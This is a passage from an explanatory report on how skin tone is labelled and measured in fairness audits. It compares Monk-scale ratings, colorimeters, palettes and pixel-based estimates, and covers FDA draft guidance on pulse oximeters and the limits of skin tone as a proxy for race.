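Better lighting reduces the problem but may not eliminate it. For *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026), researchers photographed 45 people under neutral frontal light and computed their Monk levels by comparing the photographs with evenly lit examples. Some of the computed levels still differed from people's self-ratings. The paper attributes this partly to biases in human perception, but without a separate skin measurement it is hard to know whether the computed level or the self-rating was wrong.

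Human raters can't always correct for lighting either. *Skin Tone in the Wild* warns that under intense light, a person at level 10 can look like level 3. Its annotators compared each face with example pictures taken in good and bad light, and they gave each person one label for all of their photographs. Labeling a person from several photographs is a sensible precaution, but an auditor who has only one picture of each person can't do it.

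### Would more diverse raters remove the bias?

Cook and colleagues dispute the idea that a larger, more diverse group of raters can overcome bias. They had about 250 diverse raters per image on each scale and still found the race effect.

Both teams can be right, because they measured different errors. A mix of raters evens out differences between groups of raters, such as those Schumann and colleagues found between countries. Cook and colleagues also found that Black raters gave Monk ratings about 0.3 levels lighter than White raters did. But the race of the person being rated had an effect more than six times as large, and all groups of raters shared it, so no mix of raters would cancel it.

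Raters could agree with Monk because they make the same error as he does. He judged the same kind of photographs, and if he also sees Black faces as darker than they are, his ratings would be wrong in the same way as theirs. Google didn't collect the race of the 19 people in MST-E, so researchers can't easily use the dataset to check for this.

Training might help raters separate skin tone from race. Schumann and colleagues chose people of different ethnicities for MST-E to teach this distinction. The volunteers in the study by Cook and colleagues had only a one-sentence instruction. A future experiment could train raters with MST-E and then test whether they still rate Black and White people with equally light skin differently.

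In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked 165 people in the United States to rate photographs on the Monk or Fitzpatrick scale and found no significant link between the raters' own skin tone and their ratings. But 78% of the raters were White and only 7%, or about 11 people, were Black. A study of this size could easily miss a difference of 0.3 levels, so the result does not necessarily contradict the finding about raters' own race.

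In a study by Barrett and colleagues, raters marked the lower and upper limits of a plausible range instead of choosing one level. They tended to mark narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light than when it ran from light to dark. They also agreed more about portraits than about medical pictures of skin that showed little or none of the face. The researchers suggest that a face gives raters more context, including clues to race. If so, showing the face could make ratings more consistent but less accurate.

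Auditors often can't tell how serious these problems are in a given dataset. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labeled skin tone. Only nine described the labeling process, analyzed the uncertainty and reported how many people had each skin tone.

### What do wrong labels do to an audit?

Random labeling errors make a biased system look fairer than it is. Suppose a face recognition program fails on 2% of light-skinned people and 10% of dark-skinned people. The dataset has equal numbers of both, and raters put 20% of each group in the wrong one. The auditor would then see these error rates:

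- **Labeled light:** 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%
- **Labeled dark:** 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

The true gap of 8 points shrinks to 4.8. It shrinks further if dark-skinned people are rare, as they are in many datasets. With 900 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people and the same rate of mislabeling, 180 light-skinned people end up in the dark group, where they outnumber the 80 dark-skinned people who remain. The auditor then measures error rates of 2.2% and 4.5%, a gap of just over 2 points.

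Few raters would confuse very light with very dark skin, so rating errors distort comparisons between neighboring levels the most. An error of one level can't move anyone from the 1–3 range to the 8–10 range. This is another reason to rely on comparisons between the two ends of the scale, if there are enough people at both.

Errors linked to race are harder to guard against, because they can also create a gap that has nothing to do with skin tone. Imagine 200 Black and 200 White people whose skin is equally light. A program fails on 10% of the Black people and 2% of the White people because it handles certain hairstyles badly. If raters put the Black people at level 6 and the White people at level 4, the auditor finds a failure rate of 10% at level 6 and 2% at level 4. The auditor then blames skin tone for a real bias that comes from hairstyles, and the developers may spend their time on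 exposure and lighting instead of collecting pictures of more hairstyles.

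## Would another measure do better, and what can no skin tone scale capture?

An auditor who doesn't trust Monk ratings has three main alternatives. A colorimeter measures the skin itself, software can compute lightness and hue from a photograph, and raters can use a palette with separate steps for lightness and undertone. All three have drawbacks. For example, an auditor who has only photographs of people and can't reach them can't use a colorimeter.

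### How do the alternatives compare?

The best side-by-side test comes from dermatology, where AI systems that look for skin cancer need datasets with skin tone labels. For *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025), Weir, Li and colleagues recruited 64 patients at a New York cancer center, 10 to 12 of each Fitzpatrick type. They studied 1,329 places on the patients' skin. About half were lesions, and the rest were ordinary skin at standard points such as the forehead, forearm and sole.

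Two raters independently compared patients' skin with the Monk orbs and with the Pantone SkinTone Guide, a set of 138 swatches that vary in lightness and in undertone from red to yellow. For 47 of the patients, the researchers also took three colorimeter readings at each standard point.

They reported the agreement between raters as a weighted kappa:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between the two raters / average gap expected by chance)

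A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Monk scale's kappa was 0.75, so the raters were on average a quarter as far apart as they would be by chance. The study lists the Monk levels of 587 lesions, and two lesions picked at random from that list would differ by about 2.4 levels. If the other places had a similar spread, the raters differed by about 0.6 levels on average.

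| Measure | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Monk scale | Two raters | 0.75 (weighted kappa) |
| Pantone, lightness | Two raters | 0.45 (weighted kappa) |
| Pantone, undertone | Two raters | 0.37 (weighted kappa) |
| Colorimeter ITA | Three readings by one device | 0.98 (intraclass correlation) |
| ITA from image pixels | Image against colorimeter | 0.00 to 0.19 (intraclass correlation) |

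The two-part palette did much worse than the Monk scale, and undertone was its weakest part. Adding hue to a human rating can therefore make raters agree much less. This is a problem for critics who want audits to cover hue, because raters who can't agree on someone's undertone can't reliably sort people by it.

Agreement may have fallen partly because there were so many swatches. Raters also agreed less on lightness, and Weir and colleagues suggest that they had too many choices. A palette with ten steps of lightness and only two or three undertones might do better, but the study didn't include one. The University of Leeds' *Making skin colour research more inclusive* (2026) describes a project that may provide more evidence on how people see undertones. Researchers there are working with the cosmetics company Estée Lauder to compare people's judgments of undertone with instrument readings.

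Weir and colleagues also checked how well each scale separated the colorimeter readings into groups. On one index, where lower is better, the Monk scale scored 2.7, the Pantone guide 7.6 and the Fitzpatrick scale 10.6. On another index, all three scored close to zero, which means their groups overlapped heavily.

The comparison favored the Monk scale in two ways. Raters chose a Monk level for each place on the body, whereas each patient had a single Fitzpatrick type for the whole body. The analysis also used only lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*), so any success the Pantone guide had in separating skin by redness did not count.

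The choice of scale also affected what an audit found. The researchers used a program to score 587 lesions for melanoma risk. Doctors had examined the patients and judged these lesions benign, so a high score was a false alarm. Scores were similar at most Monk levels but higher at levels 8 and 9. Scores differed less across the Fitzpatrick types, and only type VI stood out.

This suggests that Monk labels can reveal a problem that Fitzpatrick labels partly hide. But only 38 lesions were at levels 8 and 9, and none were at level 10. The statistic the researchers used to compare the groups also tends to be higher in small groups by chance, which may explain some of the Monk scale's apparent advantage.

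### Are instruments more reliable?

The colorimeter's 0.98 doesn't show that another device would give the same reading. The 36-degree gap between two devices in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* is a reason for caution.

Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues compared those devices, the Delfin SkinColorCatch and the Nix Spectro 2, with the Pantone guide and with Fitzpatrick types chosen by the participants and by an experimenter. They didn't test the Monk scale. The Delfin put two of the 52 participants below an ITA of −50°, a common cutoff for very dark skin, while the Nix put nine there.

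A difference that large could decide whether a study counts as diverse. Draft US guidance on pulse oximeters, discussed below, implies that at least 12.5% of participants, or seven people in a group of 52, should have an ITA of −50° or lower. The same group would pass if measured with the Nix but fail if measured with the Delfin. The Nix is probably less accurate, since other researchers have also found that Nix devices give darker readings than an industry standard. But Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues point out that there is no agreed gold standard to check either device against.

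Hue is a bigger problem. The correlation between the two devices was 0.98 for lightness and 0.81 for yellowness, but only 0.36 for redness. The hue angle depends on redness, so two laboratories using different devices could rank the same people quite differently from red to yellow. The low correlation might partly reflect a narrow range of redness among the participants. Even so, an auditor comparing hue should use one type of device throughout and check it against a second.

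Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues put the price of the Nix at about $1,500, the Delfin at about $8,500 and a widely used laboratory model at about $10,000. For a company recruiting people for a new dataset, this is a small expense compared with the $780,000 that Google's team spent on crowd ratings. Getting each person and the device into the same room is harder than paying for the device.

If that isn't possible, people can at least rate themselves. In the Rotterdam study described earlier, patients' own Monk ratings agreed closely with an investigator's (a weighted kappa of 0.91), though the patients didn't know the investigator's rating. Disagreements of three or more levels were more common with the Fitzpatrick scale.

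The 0.91 isn't directly comparable with the 0.75 from New York, because Diamantidis and colleagues used a version of kappa that squares the gaps between ratings. This version penalizes near misses less and usually gives higher values.

In the Rotterdam results, however, the Monk scale's ten levels grouped skin only slightly more precisely than the Fitzpatrick scale's six. Measured ITA had an average standard deviation of 11.8° within a Monk level and 13.7° within a Fitzpatrick type. Diamantidis and colleagues support the Monk scale as a label for human raters but prefer instruments, where feasible, for testing dermatology AI.

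### Should software replace human raters?

Software that measures skin color appeals to auditors because it gives the same photograph the same score every time. It is also cheap enough to run on millions of images, and it can compute hue, which human raters struggle to judge. Sony's method is the main example.

The evidence from New York shows that pixel values can differ greatly from the skin's actual color. Weir and colleagues photographed ordinary skin up close with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument with its own light, attached to either an iPod or a Canon camera. They used four lighting and contact settings and calculated ITA from the median color of each picture. Agreement with the colorimeter was very poor under every setting, even though they had calibrated the cameras' white balance at the start of the study.

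The exact numbers won't apply to portraits, because a dermatoscope isn't an ordinary camera. But portraits come from many cameras in uncontrolled light, which should make the problem worse. It is therefore hard to justify calculating an ITA from pixels and reporting it as a person's skin tone.

Human ratings held up better, though photographs affected them too. At least four weeks after the in-person ratings, one of the New York raters rated photographs of the same patients' bodies. Agreement with the rater's original ratings was 0.61 under ordinary white light and 0.66 with filters that reduce glare. Under white light, the rater chose levels that were 0.7 lighter on average. The software was compared with a colorimeter and the rater with their own earlier judgment, so the two results are not directly comparable.

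Monk and Google's team argue for human raters because raters capture social perception, which a device can't record. In a 2025 paper described by Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues, Monk and his co-authors found that perceived skin color can differ substantially from colorimeter measurements, and they treat the two as complementary.

This is a good reason to keep human raters for some audits, but a weaker reason to use them for all audits, because cameras and light sensors have no social perception. Thong and colleagues offer their method as a measure of apparent skin color, and its poor match with colorimeters doesn't count against that use. Much of the dispute goes away once auditors specify which kind of bias they are testing for.

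### Which measure suits which audit?

An auditor concerned that people discriminate by skin tone needs to measure perceived skin tone. For example, if an image generator gives criminals darker skin than doctors, the harm depends on what viewers see. *Skin and Bones* (2012), a psychology study of how skin tone and facial structure affect how typical of a race people judge a face to be, used human ratings instead of instruments for this reason.

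In a study of discrimination, the race effect that Cook and colleagues found may be part of what the researcher wants to measure. If viewers see a Black face as darker than an equally light White face, they may also treat the Black person as darker-skinned. Correcting for the effect with a colorimeter would then remove useful information.

It also matters who rates skin tone. In *Skin-tone discrimination by Whites and Africans* (2018), a study of African immigrants in Norway, participants rated their own skin tone and the person running the survey rated it too, but the two ratings correlated only moderately. For an audit of how others treat people, ratings by others are better than self-ratings, and the raters would ideally resemble the people making the decisions.

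A pulse oximeter is an optical sensor that shines light into the finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that comes back out. Skin pigment can affect the estimate. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* (Weir, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis in which oximeters missed low blood oxygen in 17% of Black patients and 6.2% of white patients. How the finger looks to a person doesn't affect the sensor, so the auditor needs measured skin color, preferably from the spot where the sensor sits.

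The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance document, recommends using both the Monk scale and a colorimeter. Its main requirements for skin tone are:

- At least 150 healthy participants, with at least a quarter of them in each of three groups (Monk levels 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10).
- An ITA of −50° or lower at the forehead for at least half of the darkest group.
- ITA readings at the place where the sensor touches the skin, as well as at the forehead.

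The second requirement prevents a manufacturer from filling the darkest group with people whom raters placed at level 8 but whose skin is only moderately dark. With 150 participants, at least 19 must have very dark skin by measurement. Diamantidis and colleagues found overlap between the same three Monk groups, which suggests that this check is needed. The difference between the Delfin and the Nix suggests that the FDA should also say more about which devices to trust.

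The guidance is still not in force. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing it was only a second-tier priority for the 12 months from October 2026, meaning the agency would publish it if it had the resources. Even the final version would be a recommendation, so manufacturers could use another approach that satisfies the law.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), a study of devices that England's health service gave to COVID patients at home, used a spectrophotometer instead of the Monk scale. The researchers took four readings on the back of each patient's hand and calculated ITA from them. This avoids the problem of raters, but it doesn't measure the skin at the fingertip, which may be lighter or darker.

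An image model such as a face detector receives only pixels, so apparent skin color is the natural measure for finding what makes it fail. But apparent color can't show which people suffer from the failures, since a light-skinned person in a dim room may look as dark in a photograph as a dark-skinned person in bright light.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of faces that look dark in the photograph and 2% of the rest. Of the dark-skinned people in the test, 90% look dark in their photographs, and so do 20% of the light-skinned people. The error rates for the two groups of people are then:

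- **Dark-skinned people:** 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%
- **Light-skinned people:** 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

Pixel measurements would point the developers to dark-looking faces as the cause. Monk ratings would show that dark-skinned people experience more than twice the error rate. An auditor needs both to explain the problem and identify who it affects. Hue should be measured from pixels, with a check on the color of the light, because human raters judge it unreliably.

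Weir and colleagues recommend that teams taking new photographs label skin tone at the same time. A team could then record a Monk level and a colorimeter reading in person, and compute the skin's apparent color from the photograph later. For old photographs, several human ratings and a pixel measurement are usually the best available, but neither can recover the skin color a colorimeter would have measured.

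### What does skin color leave out?

A single label also ignores variation across one person's body. Skin that gets a lot of sun is usually darker than skin under clothing, and the soles are usually lighter than the legs. A Monk level chosen from a face may therefore be wrong for a system used to examine feet. In the New York study, ratings from photographs also agreed least with in-person ratings on the soles, with a kappa of about 0.4.

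Skin color can also change with health. In their survey, Weir, Dempsey and colleagues list jaundice, anemia and flushing among the causes. Testing can easily leave out people with uneven skin tone. The FDA draft recommends excluding them if the unevenness is at the forehead or the sensor, which makes the measurements cleaner but leaves the device untested on people with patchy pigment loss there.

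Some causes of bias are associated with skin color but separate from it. An FDA advisory panel concluded in 2022 that factors other than pigment, including poor blood flow, explain part of the difference in oximeter accuracy between patients with dark and light skin. In face recognition, face shape may matter, and the results for dreadlocks in FACET suggest that hair may too. Two people whose skin is identical by every measure in this section can still get different results from the same program.

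Skin tone is a poor proxy for race for similar reasons. White and East Asian people may have the same Monk level. If a face recognition program confuses East Asian faces more often, and both groups have the same mix of skin tones, an audit by Monk level will show no gap. Race is also a poor proxy for skin tone, since members of one race can differ greatly in color. The FDA states in a footnote to its draft that the Monk scale "is not a proxy for racial and ethnic diversity", and it asks manufacturers to record race and ethnicity separately. Weir, Dempsey and colleagues likewise recommend balancing datasets by both.

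Race is also a social category, which people infer from ancestry, names, speech and much else besides appearance. A program that screens written job applications receives no images of the applicants, but it may still treat them differently because of their names or neighborhoods. An auditor would have to compare applicants by race to find that bias, and no measure of skin color would help.
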